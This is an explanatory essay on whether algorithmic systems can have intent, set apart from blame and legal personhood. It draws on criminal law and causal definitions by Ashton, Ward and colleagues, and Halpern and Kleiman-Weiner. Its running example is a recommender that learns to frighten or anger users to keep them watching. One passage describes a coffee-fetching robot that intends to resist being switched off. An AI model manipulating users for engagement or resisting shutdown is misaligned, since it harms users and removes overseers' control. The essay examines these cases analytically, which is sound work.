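# Attributing Intent to Algorithmic Systems, Apart from the Question of Blame

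## Intent, blame and legal personhood are three questions

Intent is the purpose with which something acts. Attributing intent to an algorithmic system means claiming that the system itself had a purpose, for instance that a trading program placed an order to mislead other traders. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such claims are ever true and what would make them true. The dispute matters in practice because many algorithms now learn their own ways of reaching a goal, so they can do harm that no person chose.

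Suppose the owner of a video platform gives its recommendation algorithm one objective, to keep people watching for as long as possible. Training leads the algorithm to show some users videos that frighten or anger them. Those users then stay longer, so further training reinforces the pattern. No engineer programmed this method and no manager asked for it. Did the algorithm distress these users on purpose? Does it deserve blame? Is it a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights and duties and be sued or charged in its own name?

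Writers on AI and crime often don't separate the questions of intent, blame and legal personhood. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists together the traditional reasons why an AI agent cannot answer for a crime: it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity or knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that software can perform the outward act of a crime, such as breaking into a computer system, but cannot have the guilty mind the crime requires because it is not sentient. Each of these reasons may be correct, but each needs its own support because one can hold when another does not.

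Of the three questions, personhood has the clearest answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that no AI system is a legal person. A legislature could change that without any change to the systems themselves. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes personhood as a formal device that lets an entity act in law. Companies have this status, and so do newborn babies, although babies cannot yet do much with it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that in several US states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. The software making the company's decisions is still not a legal person, although the company is.

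Even legal duties do not require personhood. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose a category of "legal actors", which can act on their own and owe duties but need not have rights. They argue that the law can sensibly place obligations on an entity that can reason about the law and adjust its behaviour accordingly. Slaves historically had duties without rights, an ugly precedent that O'Keefe and colleagues reject as a model, but the idea is still coherent. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (2026) does propose a corporate-style legal form for AI systems, but it disclaims any view that they feel desire or fear. It uses "want" to mean only that a system behaves in ways that tend to bring something about.

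Intent and blame can also occur without each other. A cat creeps through the grass to catch a bird, but nobody thinks the cat deserves punishment. A person who shoots an attacker in self-defence intends to shoot but may be blameless. Chan and Simester (2011) write in *Four functions of mens rea* that a defendant who successfully pleads insanity may still have had the state of mind that the offence requires. People can also be blamed for what they did not intend, as careless drivers are.

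So one can consistently hold that the recommender distressed its users on purpose, that it deserves no blame and that it is not a legal person. One can also investigate its purpose with an experiment that has no bearing on blame or personhood. Engineers could retrain the algorithm in a simulation where calm users watch for as long as frightened ones, and see whether it still learns to frighten people. If it stops, that is some evidence that the distress served to hold attention.

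### What the mental element of an offence is for

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into an act element (*actus reus*), which is the outward conduct with its circumstances and results, and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is the state of mind the offence requires. The Model Penal Code, a template that many US states have drawn on, ranks the mental elements from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Strict liability sits below all four and requires no mental element for at least some part of the offence.

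The ranking is easiest to see with a human editor who picks videos for a website, one of which badly frightens viewers. She acts with purpose if she picked it to frighten them. She acts with knowledge if she wanted only a large audience but was practically certain that the video would frighten them. She is reckless if she saw a serious and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway. She is negligent if she missed a risk that a reasonable editor would have noticed. Under strict liability, she is liable for the result whatever her state of mind. Terms and boundaries vary between countries, and English law counts some cases of knowledge as a form of intent.

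The legal philosopher A. P. Simester has argued for years that this ladder does more than rank people by guilt. Simester (2021), in *Fundamentals of criminal law*, maintains that the doctrines on the mental element are not always driven by culpability, meaning whether someone deserves blame. According to his earlier article with Winnie Chan, the mental element helps grade guilt and also marks out which conduct the law forbids.

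Chan and Simester illustrate this second job with a man who stalks towards someone with his fist drawn back. He may be about to strike, or he may be a law professor acting out a scene for his students. An onlooker who knows only his movements can't tell whether he is doing anything wrong. Such cases are common in economic life. A shopkeeper who cuts her prices to compete does no wrong, even if she foresees that a rival will go out of business. But on Chan and Simester's account, she does wrong if she cuts them in order to drive the rival out. Her purpose turns lawful conduct into a wrong, and her degree of guilt is a later question.

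They also connect the mental element with liberty. A law against damaging property that covers only deliberate and reckless damage leaves people free to be careless, while one that also covers negligence would make them check and double-check what they do. The choice of mental element therefore sets the scope of the prohibition. Some philosophers of criminal law dispute that the mental element has this role, but the case of the raised fist does not depend on it.

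The second job matters for algorithms because it can be done when there is no one to punish. A rule might forbid a platform from distressing its users in order to hold their attention, but allow it to offer sad films and grim news. Whether a recommender breaks that rule depends on what the distress was for. A regulator who wants the practice to stop needs to know that, and so does a company that wants to check its software before release. Chan and Simester wrote about human defendants, and showing that an algorithm can have the purpose the rule requires takes a further argument. But the objection that machines cannot be guilty is beside the point, because the rule does not depend on guilt.

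### Programmed tools and learned systems

The problem hardly arose with older software. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that makes the platform show a frightening video whenever a user seems about to leave. The program has a purpose only in the way a mousetrap does, and we can find that purpose by asking what the programmer was trying to do. If the program does something the programmer never foresaw, the cause is usually a coding mistake, which has no purpose behind it.

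A learned system acquires its behaviour from training. In reinforcement learning, a common method, the algorithm tries actions and receives a score. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes the basic step, in which training makes the system more likely to choose an action if that action turns out more likely than another to bring about the rewarded outcome. After enough repetitions, the system has a settled policy, or pattern of which action to take in which situation. People chose the objective and the training procedure, but not the policy.

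*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model of a recommender and a user who prefers either comedy or drama. The recommender can show comedy, drama or addictive material, and it scores one point if the user watches and nothing otherwise. The user watches anything that matches the preference or is addictive. Two policies therefore earn a perfect score: showing people what they like, and showing everyone addictive material. Someone who read only the owner's instructions could not tell which policy the system would end up with. The owner's purpose, more watching, therefore does not explain why the system manipulates people instead of showing them what they like.

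Gervais and Nay describe this situation when they write that AI systems form plans and intermediate goals that nobody specified in advance, and that often no individual can plausibly be said to have intended the precise act. Someone may still be responsible. The platform's owner picked an objective with obvious dangers, and O'Keefe and colleagues insist that assigning duties to an AI agent does not remove any from its developers and users. A manager who sees the complaints, works out what the recommender is doing and leaves it running has also adopted its method, even if nobody chose it at first, and the ordinary legal questions about state of mind then apply to that manager.

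### Three senses of intention

Saying that something acted "on purpose" can mean more than one thing. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the starting point for most later philosophy on the subject, introduces intention under three heads: intentional action, the intention with which someone acts, and intention for the future. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff uses a similar division, taken from H. L. A. Hart, and illustrates it with a trip to Glasgow. I may intend to go tomorrow but have done nothing about it yet, I may buy the ticket intentionally, and I may travel with the further intention of visiting my aunt. Anscombe doubted that the word "intention" has three different meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the field's main task as finding what unites the three.

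The three questions can have different answers for the same event. Anscombe imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned, and who says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. He does not pump with the intention of poisoning anyone, but accounts differ on whether he poisons the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the poisoning as intentional, since he foresees the deaths and carries on. For Anscombe it is not intentional, because an action is intentional only if a certain kind of "Why?" question applies to it, and his reply is not the right kind of answer. The same difficulty arises for the recommender if distress is merely a by-product of videos that hold attention for some other reason.

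Anscombe's account of intention gives reasons both for and against attributing intent to machines. She denied that calling an action intentional refers to an extra feature present when someone acts, and she thought introspection was useless for explaining intention. She also discussed intention in animals. These points make a machine's lack of a human inner life weaker evidence against intent. But she also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe themselves, and a recommender that only ranks videos has no evident counterpart to that knowledge.

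Michael Bratman's planning theory treats intentions for the future as commitments. An agent can have conflicting desires at the same time. An intention, however, settles a course of action and narrows what the agent goes on to consider, as *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) summarises the view. For example, someone who has decided to take the morning train stops comparing flights. Computer scientists adopted the idea early, in programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

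Most proposals for learned systems concern the intention with which a system acts. Ward and colleagues explicitly formalise this notion and distinguish it from intentional action and intention for the future. It suits machines because it concerns the reasons for a choice, which researchers can probe by changing the circumstances and watching whether the choice changes. It also suits the criminal law, which does not penalise an intention that nobody has begun to act on. Theft, in Duff's example, requires taking something with the further intention of keeping it from its owner for good. One partial exception is *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that begins from Anscombe's three forms but defines a machine's intention through goals that persist over time, which is closer to Bratman's commitments. The thesis also records that researchers who wrote a standard textbook on multi-agent systems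 called the search for a formal definition "the road to hell".

Scholars disagree about how to decide whether the recommender showed those videos intending to distress its users. Ward and colleagues treat intent as a fact about how a system decides, which investigators can establish by finding out which outcomes its choice depended on. Followers of the philosopher Daniel Dennett predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals, an approach he called the intentional stance. On their view, the recommender has the intention if that is the best explanation of what it does. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, hold that present AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, and that the law should judge their use by objective standards such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay regard intent as something the law assigns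 for its own purposes, so a court need only decide whether treating the recommender's conduct as intentional would serve the legal rule in question.

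## Definitions of machine intent drawn from criminal law

If intent is a fact about how a system decides, we should be able to say which fact. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, the computer scientist Hal Ashton (2021) tries to do so using criminal law, dividing intent into parts that an investigator can check separately: whether the system had other options, what it could observe, what it expected each option to cause, and which results it aimed at. None of these parts refers to consciousness or a human brain.

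The best support for this approach is how courts treat people. English law judges intent by what the accused actually foresaw. In *DPP v Smith*, reported in 1961, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held instead that people intend the natural consequences of what they do. The law soon dropped that rule because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. Two people can therefore do the same thing with the same result, and only one of them may have intended it. Since the act and the result are the same, the difference must lie in how each person came to act.

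An algorithm's choices also depend on its internal state, which investigators can often examine more closely than a person's mind. The trial judge in the murder case *R v Moloney* reminded jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head and look in. But engineers can read a program's stored values, and if they can't interpret them, they can still rerun the situation in a simulator, much as air accident investigators reconstruct a crash.

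Earlier formal accounts of intent started from psychology or moral philosophy. Ashton prefers to start from the law because courts and legislatures have refined its concept of intent in public. A programmer who invents a private definition has no democratic authority to change what a legal word means, and may pick the version that is easiest to code. A court is also more likely to agree with the results of a company's software tests if the company used a legal definition.

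English courts avoid defining intent. In *Moloney*, Lord Bridge advised judges to "leave it to the jury's good sense". Ashton therefore had to piece together a definition from textbooks, draft codes and cases, mostly English with some American, and lawyers could dispute parts of it.

### Seven requirements

Ashton draws seven requirements for any definition of algorithmic intent from these materials. One is that the agent must foresee that its action could cause the result. A man who slams a door does not intend to hurt his neighbour if, through a freak chain of events, a picture falls on the neighbour's head. But the result need not be likely. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill. Otherwise people could attempt crimes with impunity whenever they were unlikely to succeed.

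Foresight is also subjective, meaning that it depends on what the agent believes. In the English case of *Taaffe*, a man brought cannabis into the country believing that it was currency and that importing currency was a crime. Importing currency was legal, so on the facts as he believed them he did not intend to import anything illegal.

Intent also does not depend on success. If undercover police sell someone a fake bomb and he plants it, believing it is real, he still intends an explosion. Similarly, a program can intend a result that it wrongly predicts because its model of the world is inaccurate.

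Someone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. In a 1960 case, a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption, and the court found that he intended to corrupt a public official. A side effect can also count as intended if the person knows it is almost certain to happen, which Jeremy Bentham called oblique intent. The standard example is an aircraft owner who plants a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off. Intent also requires commitment, so someone who has worked out how to rob a bank does not intend the robbery until he commits to carrying it out.

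### Direct intent and the problem of aim

An agent directly intends a result, on Ashton's definition, if four conditions hold when it acts:

- *Free agency*: it could have done something else.
- *Knowledge*: it can observe the result or infer it.
- *Foreseeable causation*: on its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- *Aim*: it aims at the result or desires it.

Ashton uses the example of a video recommender to interpret the EU's draft ban on manipulative AI. The recommender could have shown something other than frightening videos, it records how long each user stays, and its training linked frightening videos to longer viewing. Its score also rises with viewing time, so it appears to aim at longer viewing. If so, it directly intends longer viewing, even if frightening videos keep only a few users watching longer.

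The definition depends mostly on the condition of aim, which is also the least clear. The criminal lawyer J. C. Smith observed that attempts to define intent often just move the ambiguity to another word, such as "purpose". "Desire" is no better, since patients go to the dentist to have a tooth pulled even though nobody enjoys it.

At first Ashton tried to do without such words. In the 2021 version, an agent also counts as aiming at a result if it had alternatives that were less likely to cause that result. This test is far too broad. Driving to work wears out tyres faster than staying at home, but people do not drive to work in order to wear out their tyres. Ashton noticed the related problem that a car that always chose the action least likely to cause harm might never drive at all.

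He later replaced this clause with a counterfactual one. An agent aims at a result if it would have chosen a different action had the original action been unable to produce that result. The commuter aims to reach the office but not to wear out her tyres, because she would take the train if driving could not get her to work, but would still drive if it could not wear out the tyres.

This is a reasonable answer to Smith because it replaces a vague word with a question about choices, which engineers can test. Ward and colleagues pursue a similar idea with causal models. But the counterfactual clause can fail when either of two outcomes would be enough to motivate the act. Suppose the aircraft owner has two insurance policies and would plant the bomb for either payout. Taking away one payout would not change his decision, so the test implies that he aims at neither. *Extending counterfactual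 accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) raises this case against a similar definition and suggests treating such outcomes as a group. That works for the two payouts, but someone still has to decide which outcomes belong together.

### Distress as a means and as a side effect

Under Ashton's definition of means-end intent, an agent that directly intends an end also intends a means to it if the agent's actions in pursuit of the end cause the means and the end cannot come about without it. Ashton gives means-end intent the same legal weight as direct intent. Suppose a recommender directly intends longer viewing, and only upset users keep watching. If its actions in pursuit of longer viewing upset users, it also intends their distress.

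The word "necessary" is too strict if taken literally. A burglar who breaks a window intends to break it even if he could have come in through an unlocked door. A recommender that upsets users with frightening videos to keep them watching might have been able to do so with comedy. The counterfactual clause handles these cases better. If throwing a brick could not break the window, the burglar would not throw it. If frightening videos could not upset people, and therefore could not keep them watching, the recommender would show comedy instead. In both cases the agent directly intends the means it chose, although other means were available.

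Now suppose that the frightening videos hold attention because they are fast and loud. They almost always upset people who watch for long, but a user who stayed calm would watch just as long. The recommender would make the same choice if its videos upset nobody, so it does not intend distress either directly or as a means.

A recommender that intends longer viewing may obliquely intend the distress that almost always comes with it. Ashton's definition of oblique intent requires that the agent intends some result other than the side effect or its avoidance. The agent must also estimate that the side effect is almost certain, either because of the action itself or because the action achieves its aim.

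Ashton expects oblique intent to matter more for algorithms than direct intent, since a system with a single objective is more likely to cause harm as a side effect than to aim at it. Oblique intent may also be easier to prove, because a court need only find that the system was aiming at something other than avoiding the harm, without identifying what that was.

Ashton's definition goes somewhat further than English law. In the leading case, a man named Woollin killed his three-month-old son by throwing him onto a hard surface. According to e-lawresources' summary of *R v Woollin*, the trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if Woollin realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords quashed the murder conviction and substituted manslaughter. Judges now direct juries in such cases that they may not infer intent from foresight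 unless death or serious injury was virtually certain and the defendant appreciated this.

A case note from the LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, describes a later appeal about youths who threw a robbery victim off a bridge into a wide river after he had said he could not swim. The defence argued that *Woollin* had replaced a rule of evidence with a rule of law, but the court held that the law had not gone that far. Under the court's reading, near-certain foresight is strong evidence of intent, but a jury must still decide whether the defendant had it. Ashton's definition instead makes near-certain foresight a form of intent. The law may also change. The Law Commission closed the consultation for its *Law of homicide* review, which covers England and Wales, on 30 September 2026 and has yet to settle its final policy.

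### Near-certain harm from an unlikely plan

When a plan will probably fail, the harm it would cause can be unlikely overall but almost certain if the plan succeeds. Suppose that a frightening video has a 10% chance of drawing a user into a long session, that 99% of the users it draws in become distressed, and that everyone else leaves unharmed. The chance that the video will distress any given user is about 10% (0.10 × 0.99), but it rises to 99% if the recommender achieves its aim of a long session.

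Ashton's definition counts this as oblique intent because it depends on what would happen if the plan succeeded. It follows a Home Office draft bill, under which a person intends a side effect if he knows it would ordinarily occur "if he were to succeed in his purpose of causing some other result". Under the US Model Penal Code, by contrast, knowledge requires awareness that the result is "practically certain". A 10% chance falls far short of that, so a person who took such a risk might at most be reckless.

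Ashton illustrates the same contrast with a bomb that has a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably survive the flight, but they are certain to die if the bomb explodes as its owner wants. If only the overall probability mattered, the owner could avoid a finding that he intended their deaths by choosing an unreliable bomb. This is a good argument for Ashton's rule, and it matches the treatment of the distant assassin. However, the wording he relies on comes from a draft, and the direction in *Woollin* refers to virtual certainty "as a result of the defendant's actions", which reads more like the American test.

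The difference narrows when software acts on many people. If the outcomes for different users are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 users becomes distressed is 1 − 0.901¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. So the recommender is practically certain to distress somebody, although it probably won't distress any particular user. The answer under the Model Penal Code would then depend on whether the offence concerns harm to a specific person or to anyone.

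Oblique intent needs an exception for outcomes that someone is trying to prevent. Ashton imagines a robot surgeon that removes brain tumours with more skill than any human. One patient has almost no chance of surviving the operation and none without it. The robot operates and the patient dies. Without the exception, the robot would have obliquely intended the death, because it was an almost certain consequence of operating. Ashton's definition excludes the death because the robot was trying to achieve the opposite, saving the patient's life.

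The exception is narrow because it covers only results the actor is trying to avoid. Surgery leaves wounds, and the robot does not operate in order to avoid them. A father who throws his child out of a burning house may know that the fall will break bones, and on a strict reading he obliquely intends the injury. The law has other ways to excuse such people, including the defence of necessity.

### Intending something in advance

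Suppose next that the recommender behaves harmlessly until a user clicks on a certain kind of "trigger" video, and only then tries to draw the user into a long session by causing distress. Under Ashton's definition, an agent has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend the result through some action, and is already committed to taking that action if the situation arises. A recommender whose policy no longer changes has such a commitment, however rarely users click. If it can also foresee the click, it has ulterior intent from the start.

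Courts have disagreed about conditional intent in people. Ashton cites *Holloway v. United States*, in which a carjacker argued that he would have killed drivers only if they refused to hand over their keys. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence, but other courts have accepted similar ones for other crimes. Ashton sides with the legal scholar J. J. Child, who holds that every intention about future conduct is conditional. Child also asks what the person's state of mind would be when the time came to act. Two hunters who agree to shoot whatever comes out of the bushes are reckless about killing a person, but they intend to kill if they agree to shoot even when they can see that it is a person.

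Ulterior intent closes the loophole that would arise if an algorithm arranged matters so that it later had only one option. At that later time it would lack free agency, and therefore direct intent, but investigators could still find intent from when it made the arrangement.

The commitment condition does not transfer well to software. In people it separates intentions from mere plans. A program with a fixed policy is committed to everything it would do in every situation, so the condition rules nothing out, whereas a program that is still learning may be committed to nothing, even if it is heading towards the same behaviour. Ashton also suggests that, under the UK's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, an AI with ulterior intent to commit a crime would already be committing one when its owner deploys it, which he compares to the "pre-crime" of *Minority Report*. But the Act requires an act that is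 "more than merely preparatory", and deploying a program may not qualify.

### Can a system without a model foresee anything?

All four definitions require foresight, and some learned systems seem to have none. A model-free reinforcement learning system has no component that predicts what will happen next, so it appears to fail the condition of foreseeable causation every time, however purposeful its behaviour looks.

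Ashton replies that habitual actions can still be intended. A commuter who has made the same journey hundreds of times gets home without thinking about the route, but we still say that she intends to go home. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, by Ashton and the psychologist Matija Franklin, applies a test from Duff, under which people intend an effect if they would consider the action a failure without it. Many reinforcement-learning systems keep a running estimate of the expected reward from each situation. Investigators can treat a fall in this estimate as a measurable sign of failure, as when a user leaves after a frightening video. If the estimate does not fall when a user stays but remains calm, distress was probably not the aim.

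The comparison with the commuter is imperfect because she can say where she is going if someone stops her. Ashton and Franklin draw on the philosopher Schlosser, who accepts that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention at some point. A model-free program has never done so, and they accept that it cannot explain its own actions.

They therefore treat the training environment as part of what investigators should examine. The policy came from the link between frightening videos and longer viewing in the simulator or training data. This makes the question answerable, but it changes the original claim, because intent is no longer a fact about the program alone. Two identical programs could have different intentions because they learned in different environments, and a regulator without access to the training data might be unable to tell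 which intention a program had.

Recent research suggests that Ashton may not always need this move, because a system can learn to predict without having a separate part for it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment behaves. Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and observe which one it pursues. The choice reveals which goal is more likely to succeed, and enough choices reveal the probability of each change in the environment.

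The theorem also limits the error in the recovered estimate. If the true probability of a change is p, the estimate is off by at most √(2p(1−p) / ((n−1)(1−δ))), where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 24 percentage points when n is 11 and about 7 when n is 101. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to less general agents.

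Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action need not learn any such model. They caution that their theorem shows that a policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. This matters for intent because a prediction that plays no part in a choice cannot explain it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers apply the term "world model" to anything from video generators to learned simulators, so saying that a system has no world model may mean several things.

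In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for predictions that a system does use. They studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Simple classifiers trained on the agent's internal activity could predict where it would later walk and in which direction it would push each box. These internal plans improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

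The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's plans by changing its internal activity to mark the short route as one it would never take. Depending on which layer of the network they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in only 4% to 34%. So the agent's expectations about the future helped determine what it did, which is the kind of fact Ashton's definitions require.

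Sokoban is a small, fully visible world, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether model-free agents in general learn to plan. The theorem does not settle the question for the recommender either, because it concerns agents that can pursue many different goals and the recommender has only one. Engineers would have to run similar experiments on the recommender to find out whether it predicts its users' distress and whether that prediction affects what it shows them.

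## Causal tests for what a system intended

Ashton's counterfactual clause concerns what an agent would have done if its action could not produce a particular result. Ward and colleagues instead consider what would happen if the result were guaranteed anyway. On their account, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She would have no reason to water them if they were sure to grow without her, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow.

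The test separates aims from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light it if Alice's car were going to burn anyway. So he intended the payout but only foresaw the loss of the car.

The means to a goal also count as intended. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist attempts to switch it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any that were bound to happen without its help.

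### From trolley problems to causal models

The idea of a causal test for intention comes from psychology. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (2015), Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues tried to explain how people infer intentions in the trolley problem, where someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a side track where it will kill one. They drew the choice as an influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for decisions, states of the world and utilities (numbers for how much the agent values a result). An outcome counts as intended if removing its node would change the agent's best plan. The death on the side track is not intended, because the agent would still divert the trolley to save the five if that node were removed.

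In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only if it hits the man on the loop. Under the model, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him. That could explain why people find diverting the trolley less acceptable in the loop case, even though the same numbers of people die and are saved.

The researchers also asked 100 people about 11 versions of the side-track story, with strangers or the agent's brother on the tracks. The model fitted their answers closely (R = 0.97), though it had five adjustable parameters. This is good evidence that people use something like the counterfactual test when they attribute intent to each other, but it doesn't show that the test holds for machines.

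*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) rebuilt the definition of intention on causal models, which use equations to specify how each variable depends on the others. Its test holds an outcome at the value the agent's action would give it, rather than deleting the outcome, and checks whether some alternative then becomes at least as good as that action.

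Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow an agent to act for several reasons at once. Suppose a bomber gains 50 units of utility from each of two deaths. If one death were guaranteed whatever he did, he would still act to cause the other, but he would not act if both were guaranteed. They therefore look for a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove the agent's reason to act, and count everything in the set as intended. This also handles the aircraft owner with two insurance policies, and nobody has to decide beforehand which outcomes belong together.

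The definition so far identifies only which variables the agent meant to affect. To find the result it intended, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick the best one for the agent among those it considers possible. Ward and colleagues show that this rule can give the wrong answer. Suppose some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest possible score, although the recommender cannot make anyone fall asleep. The 2018 definition implies that the recommender intends users to fall asleep with the app running and does not intend the watching it actually causes.

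Ward and colleagues fix both faults by tying intent to the circumstances in which the agent makes a difference. They prove that, under their definition, if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm shows why the model has to be the agent's own. Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian. As far as Louis knew, the pedestrian was someone else, and hitting him gained Louis nothing. An investigator who used a model of the true facts would wrongly conclude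 that Louis intended to kill his uncle this way.

### The inequality

Ward and colleagues state their definition in a structural causal influence model. For the recommender, this contains a chance variable (what the user likes), a decision (what to show) and a utility (the score), with functions that determine how each depends on the others. It also has background factors with known probabilities, and a "setting" is one way that all of these could turn out. An agent that follows policy π intends an outcome if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

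EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed in W).

EU is expected utility, the average score weighted by probability. Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome in question. For each of those variables, W lists the settings in which we hold it fixed at the value it would have had under π. In all other settings, π̂ has its normal effects. The left side is therefore the score the agent expects from its actual policy, π, and the right side is the score it would expect from the alternative, π̂, if the fixed results occurred anyway.

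Y and W must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller selection of variables or settings satisfies the inequality. Without this rule, we could fix the loss of Alice's car along with Bob's payout. The inequality would still hold, and the loss of the car would wrongly count as intended.

In the comedy-and-drama model of the recommender, half the users have each taste, and all of them also watch anything addictive.

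| Policy | Score from comedy fans | Score from drama fans | Expected score | Expected score if drama fans watch regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always show addictive material | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always show comedy | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Match each user's taste | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the trained system shows everyone addictive material, and the alternative is to show everyone comedy. The actual policy earns 1 and the alternative earns 0.5, so the inequality fails if we fix nothing. If we fix drama fans' response at "watch", the alternative earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the inequality holds. The recommender therefore showed addictive material intending to get drama fans to watch. Comedy fans would have watched under either policy, so in this comparison the recommender did not intend to get them to watch.

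The result changes if the only alternative is to match each user's taste. That policy already earns 1, so the inequality holds with nothing fixed, and no larger selection can be minimal. The system then does not intend users to watch, even though its score comes entirely from watching. Both policies keep everyone watching, so the pursuit of viewing time cannot explain the choice between them.

### Choosing the alternatives and the variables

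Someone therefore has to decide which alternatives to include. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the included alternatives the reference set, and give an example in which the choice of set matters morally. A man can save two people and ruin his new shoes, save one other person and keep his shoes clean, or do nothing. He values each life saved at 10, the shoes at 10.5 and the trouble of a rescue at −1. He saves the one person, because that is worth 9 to him and saving two is worth only 8.5.

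If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended to save a life. If we also compare it with saving two people, he intended to protect his shoes as well, since he would have preferred to save two if his shoes had been safe (19 against 9). Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set should often contain the default action and the choice society regards as moral.

That advice is sensible, but following it makes intent depend partly on a social judgment, when it was supposed to be a fact about how the agent decides. That judgment could also decide a legal case. If a platform persuaded a court to compare its recommender only with the policy of matching users' tastes, the court would find no intention to keep people watching.

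The choice of variables matters too. In the loop version of the trolley problem, if the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intends only the collision, but if a single variable covers both, the agent also intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him, and they accept that intention depends on the model.

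Similarly, an engineer studying a recommender that frightens its users might model alertness and distress separately and find that the recommender intended only to make them alert. To justify that model, the engineer would need evidence that the recommender itself distinguishes between the two.

Adding a variable can also turn an unintended result into an intended one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will get her a job, and who values both enough that either would be sufficient reason to study. Fixing the grades guarantees the job, so the minimal set contains only the grades, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. They get the right answer by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about good grades from their role in getting her hired. But they already knew which answer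 was right, and people investigating an unfamiliar machine often won't.

Ashton raises a different problem in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. The 2018 definition requires utilities for situations that could never occur, such as an insurer paying for the explosion of an aircraft that did not explode, and Ashton asks whether the utility function then implicitly contains causal information. Ward and colleagues also compare utilities after fixing outcomes, so their definition seems open to the same question. A recommender has a written scoring rule, but a trained system may not pursue the score its designers wrote down, so a test that does not require knowing what the system values would be useful.

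### Reading intent from behaviour

Ward and colleagues offer such a test. It uses a policy oracle, a hypothetical complete record of which policy the agent would adopt under every possible change to its environment. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it would adopt a different policy once the outcome was fixed, again subject to the minimality rule. Investigators can check this without knowing the agent's utilities or reading its internal states.

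The behavioural test and the inequality give the same answers if the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it would choose the best policy under every possible change. Suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when we fix an outcome at the value it has under π. Fixing it there does not change how well π performs. An optimal agent would not switch to a worse policy, so π̂ must now perform at least as well as π, as the inequality requires. Conversely, if π̂ now performs better than π, an optimal agent will switch away from π.

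If the two policies earn the same, an optimal agent might not switch. The theorem therefore also assumes that the agent chooses π over π̂ only when π earns strictly more. Even the simple recommender can face a tie, because once drama fans are sure to watch, showing addictive material and showing comedy both earn 1. If it kept its old policy, it would fail the behavioural test even though it satisfies the inequality.

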